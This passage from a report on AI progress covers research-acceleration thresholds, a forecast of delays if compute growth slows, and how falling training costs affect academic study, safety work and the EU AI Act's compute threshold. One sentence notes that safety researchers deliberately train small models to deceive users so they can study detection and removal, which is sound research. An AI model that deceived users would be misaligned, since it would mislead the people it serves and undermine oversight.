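Cunningham and colleagues calculated how useful AI would have to be for its progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (research gained per unit of ability) × (ability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

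They put the first factor at about 1 and the last at about 6.5. The middle factor must then be at least 0.15, which means one more point on the index has to raise research output by at least about 15%.

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when measured benefits were close to zero, so the reported gain averages 9% per point. This is below the threshold, even though it is based on the fourfold figure, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably too high. But the average covers more than a year, so the recent gain per point could be higher, and they think it is increasing.

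Some evidence supports the view that AI can reduce the number of experiments needed, because better choices about what to do next should mean fewer wasted runs. When Anthropic compared such choices in AI research, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models.

AI systems that help with research also need chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. If this growth continues, AI labor will compete with experiments for the same hardware.

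A shortage of good ideas may also limit AI research. In a test by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. For human contributors, each further 1% of speed cost about $2,500 in labor. The experiments were small, so the agents probably ran short of ideas before they ran short of computing power.

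None of this settles the dispute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labor replaces human labor but leaves the bottleneck in experiments to future research.

### If computing power grows more slowly

If large experiments are indispensable, a slowdown in computing would also slow AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates by how much, using METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

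In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only through experiments that use computing power. Since the time horizon and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model makes one growth rate proportional to the other:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If the growth rate of computing power halves, the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

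To partly check the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as a power law, as the model requires. But the curves flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute, and two families provide little evidence.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumes the final growth rate continues after that. AI would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. If the required success rate is 80%, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens during the slowdown.

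The delays would be longer if larger training runs bring diminishing returns. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. Adding human labor to the model made less difference, since halving computing growth then reduced time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

In the study's main model, only computing power improves algorithms, so AI researchers can't make up for missing chips. That assumes one answer to the dispute over experiments, and if they can, the study's estimated delays are too long. Since 2024, AI systems have also improved faster than the seven-month trend, and any milestone they reach before the slowdown begins isn't delayed.

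### Who gains when old experiments become cheap

Cheaper computing lets university researchers repeat an experiment with many variations to learn which parts of a method matter. Few academic groups could afford to do this when training a GPT-2-level model cost $43,000. At $43, a student can train a hundred versions for $4,300, changing the data or the random starting point each time. Independent researchers can also check published results that they once had to take on trust. Both groups gain much less when they study the newest models, because testing costs have not fallen and the experiments behind those models are still too expensive for them to repeat. By the time better hardware makes today's models affordable to study, the laboratories that built them will be working on newer ones.

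Safety researchers can train small models to have a known fault, such as a tendency to deceive users, and test ways to detect or remove it. But they can't use a cheap copy of an older model to study a dangerous ability that first appears in the largest models, so they need access to current models or enough money to run their own.

As costs fall, more people can afford to train models with abilities already known to be harmful, so someone who wants to misuse AI may not need the newest model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. At the prices given earlier, that much computing costs at least $2.3 million on H100s. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year and hardware delivered 50% more computing per dollar each year, training an equally capable model five years from now would take about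 4 × 10^22 FLOP and cost about $1,200. That is far below the threshold, so a rule based only on the number of operations would no longer cover the model. The people training it would still need the data and the improved methods, but both tend to spread. Defenders could use the same cheap models to find and fix weaknesses, provided that they started before the attackers did.
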